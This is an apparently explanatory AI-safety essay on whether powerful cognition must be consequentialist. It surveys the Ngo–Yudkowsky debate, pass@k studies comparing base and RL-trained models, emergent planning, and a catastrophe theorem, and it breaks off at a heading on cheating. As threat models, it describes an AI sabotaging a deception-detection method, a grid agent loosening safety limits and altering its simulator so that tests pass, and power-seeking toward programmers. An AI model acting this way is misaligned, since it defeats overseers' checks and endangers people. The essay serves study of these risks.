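# Safety strategies that depend on whether capable cognition must be consequentialist

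## What is the claim, and how does a safety plan come to depend on it?

Consequentialist cognition is thinking that selects outputs or actions because of the outcomes it predicts they will bring about. It matters in AI safety because the systems that worry researchers most think this way, do it well, and aim at outcomes their makers never intended. Several safety plans try to avoid such systems by relying on powerful AI that understands, answers or advises without pursuing any outcome. Some researchers doubt that this kind of AI could be powerful enough to help, because they think any mind able to do the hardest tasks has to search for ways to bring outcomes about. The general form of this view is the necessity claim, which holds that cognition able to do sufficiently hard tasks must be consequentialist.

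### Choosing by outcome

A traveller who has to be at the airport by nine thinks in this way. She compares the train with a taxi, remembers the roadworks, predicts when each would get her there, and takes the train. A burglar comparing two windows does the same, so the word carries no moral approval. (In moral philosophy, consequentialism is the theory that the rightness of an act depends on its results. The AI usage borrows the shape of that idea and leaves the ethics behind.)

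Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on AI risk, argued about this kind of thinking at length in September 2021, in written conversations that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, hosted and published. Yudkowsky's most abstract description was of a search over inputs. Each candidate goes into a function that gives its result, the result goes into a function that gives it a score, and the search returns a candidate that scores high. Write A for the set of candidate actions, P(o | a) for the probability of outcome o given action a, and S(o) for the score of that outcome. An ideal chooser then picks

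a* = the a in A that maximises Σ P(o | a) · S(o), summed over all outcomes o.

Actual minds and machines only approximate this. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, comes fairly close within its game. It looks ahead through possible continuations and prefers the move that most often leads to a win. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents it as the archetype of a consequentialist agent, and adds that we don't need to assume a chess program "wants" anything. The program only has to keep heading for checkmate whatever its opponent does.

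Plenty of impressive cognition does not look consequentialist. Ngo's example was the visual cortex, the part of the brain that turns signals from the eye into the judgement that there is a cat on the wall. It has no obvious need to compare futures. Yudkowsky agreed, but remarked that no whole animal consists of a visual cortex. He counted the cat as a rudimentary consequentialist, although it may do little explicit searching while it hunts. When it misses a mouse, small parts of its brain change, and those parts produce slightly better movements on the next hunt. Its movements all serve to catch the mouse because earlier failures shaped them. On this view, the selection by outcome can happen during a system's training, even if the system does no search when it acts.

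That definition is broad. Counting more systems as consequentialist makes it easier to show that hard tasks require consequentialism, but it also means we can infer less about danger from the fact that a system qualifies. Whether the system is dangerous then depends heavily on which outcomes it selects for.

### Goals inside a domain and goals about the world

A theorem prover can select by outcome without having any goals about the world. It searches for a string of symbols that a proof checker will accept, and it tries intermediate results because they may lead to the final one. This involves plenty of means-ends reasoning, but every outcome it scores lies inside a formal system. The search need not involve electricity, money, or whether anyone switches the computer off.

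Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed less on this example than their reputations suggest. Ngo expected that an AI trained only to prove theorems could go far beyond human ability without acquiring goals about real-world outcomes. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that a superhuman prover of formal theorems could be built without being agentic, and said that if outputting one machine-checkable proof would save the world, he would start on that project immediately. His reservation was that a machine that understood mathematics deeply, in the general way humans do, might need little more to reason about tools and people too, because humans prove theorems with abilities they first used to make tools and deal with other people.

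In science, Yudkowsky distinguished a system that only interprets observations it had no part in producing from one that also designs experiments, which requires searching for a set-up whose consequences will distinguish between two hypotheses. He considered the passive interpreter more dangerous than a system doing pure mathematics and perhaps less dangerous than the active scientist. Ngo saw these as points on a continuous scale, with physics equations near one end and people running companies near the other. He took "agentic" to mean having large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods. By that standard, a theorem prover can be thoroughly consequentialist about lemmas but hardly agentic.

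Goals about the world, unlike goals about lemmas, raise a worry about instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they serve many other goals. Examples are staying in operation and gaining resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) names Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) as the most prominent advocates of the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental ones. If they are right, we can predict some of what an agent will seek without knowing its final goals.

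*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) identifies two claims in Bostrom's formulation. The first is that gaining certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue those things, which does not follow without further argument. A chess program, for example, would probably win more games if it ran on more computers, but it never tries to obtain any because it searches only over moves on the board. Yudkowsky's answer, in effect, is that the second claim does follow when the search is wide and strong enough. He pointed out that if disposing of the programmers would lead to more paperclips, this is a fact about the world, and an effective enough search for paperclips will find it. The case for alarm therefore depends on there being systems whose search is strong and includes actions in the real world. If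 the necessity claim is true, only such systems can do the hardest tasks.

### Three versions of the claim

People who assert the necessity claim mean different things by it. The strict version is that only consequentialist cognition can do the hardest tasks. The training version is that other kinds of cognition could do them, but the methods developers use to reach that level of ability produce consequentialists. The competition version is that developers could build capable systems that aren't consequentialist, but would still end up building agents because agents win customers, contracts or wars.

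Recent writers mostly leave the strict version open and argue mainly from competition. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* describes it as debated, and not at all obvious, whether sufficient cognitive ability requires agency, but judges it likely that people will choose to create more agentic systems anyway. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that high capability and agency can in theory be separated, but names economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight as a significant driver towards autonomy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* illustrates this pressure with a firm that could have a tool send an email on instruction but would rather hand over the whole job of increasing customer satisfaction.

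Each version affects a safety plan differently. If the strict version is true, no non-consequentialist system can do a very hard task, so a plan that needs one to do so cannot work. If only the training version is true, the plan needs a new way of training. If the problem is competition, the design may be sound, but the plan can still fail if its builders lack an agreement, a law or a large enough lead that would let them use it.

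### The disagreement of 2021

The argument for the strict version starts from the premise that achieving something difficult in the world takes a long series of steps that respond to obstacles and do not undo one another. Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky, gave an example of a plan that fails in this respect. It trades five oranges for two apples, then the two apples for four oranges, and so wastes an orange. A plan without such blunders behaves as if a single coherent preference governed all its parts. Hardly any possible series of steps ends in, say, a working molecular factory, so whatever process finds one that does must somehow have selected it for its outcome. Ngo asked why a system could not make plans without being consequentialist about them, just as the visual cortex recognises objects without being consequentialist about them. Yudkowsky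 replied that this was a request for "nonwet water". A plan is a path through time to a result, and he held that the consequentialism lies in the work of finding such a path, regardless of what does that work. He inferred that a strong enough plan can be dangerous whoever carries it out.

The argument is hard to fault as an account of plans but less conclusive about planners. Ngo distinguished a system that, given a hypothetical situation and a goal, writes out a plan that would work from a system that chooses what to write in order to achieve its own goals. Both reason about consequences, but only the second can further its goals by getting the reader to comply. Yudkowsky granted that a planner for hypothetical cases is a coherent idea and might be somewhat safer. He objected that training might not produce one, and that anyone could give it the actual world as its hypothetical, making it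 as dangerous as the second system. His objection is a serious concern about careless use, but it does not show that the two systems are the same, and a safety plan might still rely on the difference between them.

Yudkowsky defended the claim as a default, not as a strict law. When Ngo summarised him as holding that an AI able to solve the difficult tasks would need a very general search, he corrected the summary: "Very very little is universally necessary over the design space." He thought one could in principle build an AI that drives red cars but not blue ones. But training usually works by gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network in small steps to improve its score, and the first good driver of red cars it finds will very probably drive blue cars too. He expected this because a hard problem contains many subproblems, and training tends to find one coherent pattern that solves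 them all before it assembles a separate solution for each. This is the training version of the claim, and the argument about plans explains why training should drift in that direction.

Ngo replied that systems may become far better than people at understanding the world before they become very agentic. He argued that people combine the two because of how they evolved. Their ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment and in social groups that rewarded the pursuit of power, and each child must learn about the world afresh because the genome passes on so little of what parents know. A network trained on mathematics or science faces much less of this pressure. He cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do some reasoning tasks but showed little agency and lost coherence over longer stretches. Even if some level of intelligence does force a system to pursue goals in the world,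 he thought that level was above the human one and that systems between the two could do useful work.

Yudkowsky was unimpressed by GPT-3, which he thought had memorised a vast number of shallow patterns. He also warned that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will overestimate how easily they separate. Ngo replied that ignorance can also mislead in the other direction, since people lump together abilities whose mechanisms they don't know. Yudkowsky agreed, adding that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would assume that any creature able to see could also hear. Neither bias comes with an estimate of its size, so this part of the argument favours neither side.

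In a later conversation of the same series, Ngo asked what successful predictions about actual minds had come from expected utility theory, the formal theory of choosing by weighted outcomes that Yudkowsky relied on. Yudkowsky pointed to the Apollo programme, in which people reached the moon using brains that evolution had shaped on the savannah. He said that he would love to have detailed advance predictions but had to reason from the available cases, which for general optimisation were natural selection and human beings. Two cases are weak evidence for a default about machines that people train quite differently. Ngo's optimism also rested on little evidence, since it drew on a handful of early systems, though later systems could add to it.

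### The test: which threshold comes first?

Soares suggested that much of the dispute came down to whether cognition that isn't frightening could end the period of acute risk, when someone might build a catastrophic AI. Put that way, the question is about which tasks such cognition can do, and one can ask it without first settling what intelligence is.

Ngo had made a similar point. Programs already outplayed every human at chess without a search general enough to attempt taking over the world, so he asked which part of Yudkowsky's view distinguished chess players from colonisers of galaxies. Yudkowsky said there was no very simple answer, but that one ingredient was generality, the ability to learn domains new to the system. This is a problem for the necessity claim. Proving an open conjecture, designing a drug and founding a large company all fall somewhere between playing chess and colonising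 galaxies. An argument that applied equally to all these tasks, including chess, would wrongly imply that chess programs are dangerous. If the argument applies only to some of them, someone has to ask of each task how agentic the first AI able to do it will be.

A safety plan makes this question definite by naming a critical task, which an AI must perform for the plan to succeed. For a given kind of system, let T be the level of capability at which it can first do that task, and let D be the level at which it becomes dangerous, meaning that it pursues outcomes nobody asked for and is too capable for people to correct. The plan can work if T is lower than D and the developer stops increasing the system's capability between T and D.

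Suppose a laboratory plans to have an AI devise a reliable method for detecting whether a trained network is concealing its aims, and that this task needs a system at level 60 on an invented capability scale. If systems trained in the laboratory's usual way become dangerous at level 80, the laboratory can build one at 65, get the method, check it, and apply it to everything it trains afterwards. If they become dangerous at level 50, every system below that level gives answers too poor to use, and the first one able to answer well already has a stake in what the laboratory can detect, so it may deliberately put a flaw in the method. The two cases differ only in whether systems become dangerous before or after they become capable enough for the task.

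Measuring capability on a single scale is a simplification. A system can be strong in biology and weak at deceiving people, so T and D depend on how its makers built and trained it. Planners can lower T by choosing an easier critical task, or raise D by choosing a kind of system that stays safe to a higher level. Either way, they need to know the system's reach, meaning the hardest task that kind of system can do. On the strict version of the necessity claim, the reach of non-consequentialist designs has a ceiling, and none of them can do a critical task above it. On the training version, D is below T for current methods, at least for hard tasks, but other methods might put D above T. Competition also limits the time available. Yudkowsky guessed that, at best, three months to two years would pass between the first AI that could scale to dangerously superhuman levels and the point at which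 too many groups had one. A laboratory that stops safely at 65 gains little if a rival goes on to 90 before the laboratory's method becomes useful.

Five families of plan depend on this ordering. Tool AI and oracle AI leave every decision to people and use the machine to supply information, options or answers, so the critical task is to give advice good enough to make more autonomous systems unnecessary. Non-agentic scientist systems, chiefly the Scientist AI proposed by the research organisation LawZero, centre on a Predictor trained to estimate what is true, with no stake in the consequences of its answers. These systems must understand the world well enough to do research or to guard against other AI. Myopic training rewards each step only for its immediate evaluation, in the hope that a system can do long and valuable work without learning to plan for distant results. AI-automated alignment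 research uses AI to work out how to make later, stronger systems safe, so the AI must be good enough at this research before it becomes dangerous itself. A pivotal act is a single action, made possible by AI, that removes the danger of someone else building catastrophic AI, and it is probably the hardest critical task of the five.

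## How far does prediction get without training on outcomes?

A language model starts out as a predictor. In pretraining, a developer feeds a neural network a huge quantity of text, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Gradient descent then adjusts the network so that it gives more probability to the token that really came next. For a text of n tokens, training minimises

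−Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), summed over t from 1 to n,

which is small when the network finds the text unsurprising. Somebody wrote the text beforehand, so nothing the network outputs can affect what it has to predict. The product is a base model. To predict the last line of a proof it has to get some mathematics right, so prediction can teach a good deal more than grammar.

Outcome-based training comes afterwards. For mathematics and code, this is usually reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes a solution and a program checks the final answer or runs a set of tests. In GRPO, the most common algorithm, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and each solution's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard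 deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every token in the correct solutions more likely, including tokens that didn't help, and every token in the wrong ones less likely.

A base model and its reinforcement-trained version share an architecture, a size and a pretraining corpus, so most of the difference between them comes from the training on outcomes. Comparing them gives the closest available measure of what a safety plan loses without such training. The comparison is flawed because people wrote most of the pretraining text while pursuing their own goals, so even a pure predictor has learned to imitate consequentialists. Developers also now add reasoning material to the training of models they still call base models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on one such model, recommends testing with many samples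 per problem, especially "after the reasoning stage". If outcome-trained systems wrote some of the text for such a stage, the comparison understates what outcome training contributes.

### Counting the problems a model can solve at all

One attempt per problem measures reliability. To estimate reach, researchers let a model try k times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, a measure called pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

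pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that all 256 attempts fail is 0.98^256, or about 0.6%, so its pass@256 is about 99.4%. If the chance per attempt is one in ten thousand, pass@256 is only about 2.5%. Pass@256 therefore separates the problems a model solves rarely from those it practically never solves. But the 256 answers are useful only if something can recognise the right one.

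Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare base and reinforcement-trained models in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they mainly compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a Llama base model with 8 billion, to versions that another group had trained by reinforcement on school and competition problems. The reinforcement-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens and hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the set than its trained version at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

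Yue and colleagues concluded that current outcome training makes a model find its existing solution paths more often and adds no fundamentally new ones. As further evidence, they showed that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked only two problems, with sixteen responses each.

Luck could explain some of the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniform random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning by hand. Of the 25 hardest school problems that the base model had answered correctly, 24 had at least one sound chain of reasoning, as did five of the six hard AIME problems. Guessing hardly helps in coding, where a program has to pass all its tests, and the curves crossed there too.

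### Does longer training reach further?

Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) argued in *ProRL* that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. Training discouraged the model from straying from a reference model, which they periodically reset. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it made.

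Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including several of the researchers behind ProRL, tested that claim question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*. Allowing up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks, they found 2,388 questions that both ProRL's second version and its starting model could solve. ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model could not, but failed on 175 that the starting model could solve. A few of the gains seemed to last. On one graph-colouring puzzle, for example, an earlier version of ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts. On another hard graph-colouring task, ProRL answered 96% of questions at the first attempt against 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. The starting model had already benefited indirectly from reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made it by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on solutions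 written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) casts doubt on the claim that base models overtake their trained versions. It re-examined nine public models and found a statistically supported crossover in only one. That result was narrow and disappeared after correction for the number of comparisons. Limits on answer length can also distort the comparison. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit on 30.6% of its attempts and its reinforcement-trained version on 12.2%, so part of the apparent benefit of training came from shorter answers.

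On 1,060 new competition problems, with a cap of 32,000 tokens, two models with 1.5 billion parameters each fell behind their starting model. One of them, ProRL, was 11.4 points ahead with one attempt per problem but 2.1 points behind with 128. For two models with 7 billion parameters, the results did not support a loss. Yang traced the losses to a small minority of problems. For example, the starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On "locked" problems like the second, ProRL usually kept giving the same wrong answer. When Yang supplied the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, it finished correctly 17% of the time.

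Yang also trained several models from one base model and tested them on 3,000 new problems, with 4,096 attempts on the hard ones. All four reinforcement-trained versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind, but by only 10 to 17 problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the larger Qwen3-14B, whose score rose by 2.1 points at one attempt but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% at 64 attempts. By Yang's standards, a drop of that size needs to be tested on a large set of problems before it is treated as established. These experiments better support the more modest finding that outcome training greatly improved reliability but enabled models to solve few problems that the starting model could not solve in many attempts.

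Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that when all the solutions in a group are wrong, the average reward is zero, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will produce no correct solution in a group of eight 99.2% of the time. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore works best on problems that the model can already solve occasionally.

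Developers have ways round this. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a base model learned early in ordinary reinforcement training to solve some problems it had previously failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When they trained only on problems where every attempt had failed, and penalised all the failures, the model's score at 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Their refined method raised that score on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On two larger tests, the method only roughly matched the base model.

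In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test problems from a family of synthetic puzzles in 128 attempts at each, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that early training exploits methods that already work and narrows the range of problems a model can solve, while prolonged training explores new methods and can widen that range. This could reconcile the conflicting findings. Outcome training can therefore extend what a model can solve, although the standard recipe seldom does.

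Training on worked solutions extends the range of problems a model can solve more reliably than reinforcement learning does. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. In Yang's experiments, the version trained on reference solutions still led by 24 problems out of 3,000 at 4,096 attempts. Cai and colleagues trained each of their models on twenty well-chosen teacher solutions in each of three rounds, followed by reinforcement learning. The average score at 256 attempts was 9.8 points above the base models' average, while ordinary reinforcement learning left it half a point below.

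Imitating solutions is a form of prediction, which is encouraging for plans to avoid training on outcomes. But someone or something has to produce the solutions first, and DeepSeek-R1 learned to produce its own partly through reinforcement learning. There may be no solutions to imitate for a critical task that nobody has done yet.

### Is picking the right answer a search for outcomes?

A base model with a low success rate can do useful work if a checker picks out its successes. Sampling 256 programs and keeping one that passes its tests fits Yudkowsky's abstract description of a consequentialist search. The model, sampler and checker together choose by outcome, even if the model on its own is a predictor.

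That concession weakens a safety plan less than it first appears to. A proof checker scores strings of symbols and a test suite scores a program's behaviour, so the search stays inside a domain, as the theorem prover's does. If the checker instead scored which of 256 emails got a customer to pay, the same procedure would select for effects on people.

The strength of the selection also matters. Choosing one output from k independent samples can multiply the probability of any given kind of output by at most k. If a base model produces a subtly manipulative answer once in a billion tries, picking from 256 samples can raise that to at most about one in four million, even if the checker favours manipulation. Selecting among outputs at the point of use also leaves the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning applies similar selection over many rounds and updates the network with the results, so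 the model keeps the habits it acquires even when no checker is present. How far those habits come to resemble goals is a separate question, and the main evidence on it is the misconduct of agents trained on outcomes.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, showed that a base model can do much of the choosing without any outside checker. A base model gives each possible text x a probability p(x). Their method draws texts in proportion to p(x)^α, with α set to 4 in the main experiments, which favours texts that the model already considers likely. The sampler writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in everything written so far, and rewrites from there to the end of the block. It then accepts the new version x′ in place of the old version x with probability

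min{1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)]},

where q(x′ | x) is the chance that the rewriting step turns x into x′. It makes ten such attempts per block before moving on.

Raising the probabilities of whole answers to a power differs from sampling at low temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose an answer can begin with A, which has one possible ending, or with B, which has two. The model gives the A answer a probability of 40% and each B answer 30%. Low-temperature sampling favours B as the first token, because the B answers have a combined probability of 60%. Raising the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power gives the A answer a weight of 0.4^4, or 0.0256, and the two B answers a combined weight of 2 × 0.3^4, or 0.0162, so A becomes the more likely opening. This method favours openings that lead to one highly probable continuation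 over openings that lead to several less probable ones.

Karan and Du's results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as percentages of problems solved with one final answer, were:

| Method | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | HumanEval (coding) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Base model at low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Base model with their sampler | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
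| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

The sampler nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on coding, which the reinforcement training had not covered. However, the sampler generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Low temperature alone produced about two-thirds of reinforcement learning's gain on MATH500, so much of the benefit of outcome training for this model may have come from stopping it from choosing unlikely tokens. Later papers have adopted the method, including *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), which uses the model's own uncertainty to guide the sampling.

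This sampler is a borderline case of consequentialist cognition. It looks ahead over whole texts and prefers some to others, but it scores them only by the probability the model assigns them. The score doesn't depend on whether the answer is true or what a reader might do with it. The method works because, on these problems, answers to which the model assigns high probability tend to be correct. On a question that most writers get wrong, the same procedure should produce the popular mistake with more confidence.

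Defenders of the necessity claim have a good argument about long tasks, where small differences in reliability add up. If a task has 100 steps and each must be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about once in 38,000 tries, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds 37% of the time. A gain that looks like mere sharpening on a short task can therefore make a long one practical. A base model can make up the difference if something checks each step before the next, since it will usually get a step right within two or three tries. Such checks are often possible for proofs and programs, but mostly not yet for research into whether an AI is hiding its aims, because people can't easily tell a correct step from a plausible one.

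### Planning that nobody built in

The comparisons so far treat a base model as something that doesn't plan, but researchers have found planning inside trained networks that have no built-in planner.

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto target squares, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, with no search procedure or separate model of the game. For each square, they could tell from the network's internal activity which way it was going to push a box off that square. When they altered this activity, the network carried out the altered plan.

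*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined the network of the chess program Leela with its usual search switched off. On a selected set of tactical puzzles, the researchers could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Altering the activity on the square of that future move made the network worse at choosing its current move.

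The case closest to ordinary prediction comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025), which traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it". Before starting the second line, the model represented candidate final words, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit".

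None of these systems is a pure predictor. The Sokoban network learned from reward, Leela learned from games guided by a search procedure, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had further training after pretraining. The rhyming case probably doesn't depend on that further training, though, because choosing a rhyme in advance helps predict the second line of a couplet. This case supports a weak form of the necessity claim, in which hard prediction leads a network to choose early steps for the sake of later ones. It gives little support to the idea that such a network has goals beyond the end of the line, since the plan for "rabbit" covers a handful of words and includes no step for influencing the reader.

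AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, shows how far a system can go without appearing to pursue goals. It takes a protein's sequence of amino acids and predicts the three-dimensional shape into which the chain folds, which no person can do by studying the sequence. Its training compared its predictions with known structures and did not reward it for what biologists did with those predictions. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reported a median error of 0.96 ångströms for the protein's backbone in a blind competition, less than the width of an atom, against 2.8 for the next best method.

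Superhuman ability on a hard scientific problem does not require a system that pursues goals in the world. Anyone who claims that capable cognition must be consequentialist has to either exclude such problems or explain why they are not hard in the relevant sense. The usual explanation is that systems like AlphaFold lack generality. AlphaFold answers one kind of question, for which biologists had spent decades collecting examples, and it doesn't decide which protein is worth studying. When researchers want a new protein for some purpose, they do the search themselves by running many candidate sequences through a predictor and keeping those with a suitable shape.

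### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

The most impressive evidence of how far AI systems can get now comes from mathematics, but those systems were trained on outcomes. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems commissioned by the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's article that month, "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!".

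Unsolved problems are a harder test, because nobody can look up the answer. *From AGI to ASI* lists several claimed solutions from 2026, including a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of a fluid under an outside force. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in "Sharing AI progress in mathematics". Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to The Next Web's "OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released", nobody has independently verified the whole collection, and OpenAI acknowledges that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. A Lean proof establishes only the statement as written in Lean, so a mathematician still has to check that this statement matches the manuscript's claim and judge whether the result is interesting.

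Even with those reservations, the results make it hard to argue that present methods can't do research mathematics. They fit Ngo's expectation that AI could far surpass people at proving theorems, but he was talking about a system trained only for that, and Astra is a general system. They also leave open whether outcome training was necessary. It may have enabled Astra to solve problems that its base model could not, or it may have made Astra reliable at problems that the base model would have solved once in many thousands of tries.

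The experiments that could distinguish between these used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and Yang's used only 100 updates of reinforcement learning. Larger models trained for far longer could behave differently in either direction. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the model behind the 722 manuscripts, because OpenAI hasn't released it or its base version. OpenAI could give the base version the same computing budget as the finished system and use a proof checker to count how many of the theorems that already have Lean statements it proves.

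## Do systems trained on outcomes pursue ends nobody gave them?

Without outcome-based training, systems are considerably less reliable and perhaps can't do as much. A developer has reason to give it up only if it makes systems dangerous. The evidence that it does comes from a theorem, a few experiments and one large accident.

### What a capable agent does with a fixed objective

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalize the worry in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. A designer's true preferences are a function r* that gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. Nobody can write r* down in full, so the agent works from a proxy, r̂, which might come from code, human ratings or a written constitution. Both functions are consequentialist, meaning they score an outcome regardless of how the agent reached it. Given the probability of each outcome under each policy (a complete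 rule for how to act), the agent picks the policy with the highest expected score under r̂.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing a policy chosen in ignorance with one that capably maximises an arbitrary reward function. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. V₀ is the best expected true reward available from a policy chosen in such ignorance. A highly capable robot that maximises an arbitrary reward function will rearrange the world to suit that function. V̄ is the expected true reward from the best such arbitrary function, and σ̄ is the standard deviation. They have in mind settings where V̄ and σ̄ are close to zero and V₀ is well above them. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† somewhere between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀.

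Their main theorem is that an agent of this kind can stay above the threshold only if

I(r*; r̂) ≥ D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2) / p.

The left side is the number of bits the proxy carries about the true preferences. D(a ‖ b) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two coins are if they land heads with probabilities a and b. The divisor p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the single most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or about half a gigabyte.

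The division by p arises because the designer fixes the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes will be attainable. If each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the proxy has to be accurate for roughly a billion of its highest-ranked outcomes before the agent finds one it can reach. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer can forbid a trick like this once someone has thought of it, but nobody can list them all in advance.

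How alarming the theorem is depends on its conditions. Half a gigabyte is a lot of human ratings but very little compared with the text used in pretraining, which also carries information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues expect the true requirement to be far larger, because describing one outcome might take terabytes and the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But picking out some safe outcome can take far fewer bits than describing one completely. The 0.001 in the example above would have to shrink to about one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion for D to reach a terabyte.

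The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one blackout is bad gives no information about a blackout a minute later. A second theorem relaxes this by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, and p becomes the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p stays tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. That is plausible for narrow groups, but a capable agent could nearly always reach a group as broad as "the grid stays up and nobody is hurt". In that case p is close to 1 and the requirement falls to a few bits. A further assumption is that the designer's values are independent of what is attainable, although people form most of their preferences about the world they live in.

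Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, about an agent that is penalized for straying from the harmless, ignorant policies. If some of those policies are better than others, then however little information the proxy carries, there is some proxy and some penalty strength with which the agent does better than V₀. They conclude that under a fixed consequentialist objective, avoiding catastrophe requires limiting capability, and that the right limit leaves a useful agent. This supports the hope that an AI can be useful before it is dangerous. But the proof gives no minimum size for the gain, so an agent limited enough to be safe might be far from able to do a plan's critical task.

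Marklund and colleagues point out the largest gap themselves. Developers usually stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters. Such a model is not explicitly maximising anything, and it is an open question whether it behaves as if it were.

A related argument is that agents will seek power whatever their final goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds some truth in this for agents that maximise expected utility and whose goals we know nothing about. But it argues that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. For example, whether a large sum of money or a seat in government gives more power depends on the agent's purposes. The prediction is firmer for an agent with a real chance of near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. The analysis draws the agent's goals at random to represent our ignorance,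 favouring no outcome in advance. But training favours some goals over others, so we need to look at what it produces.

### Learning to cheat

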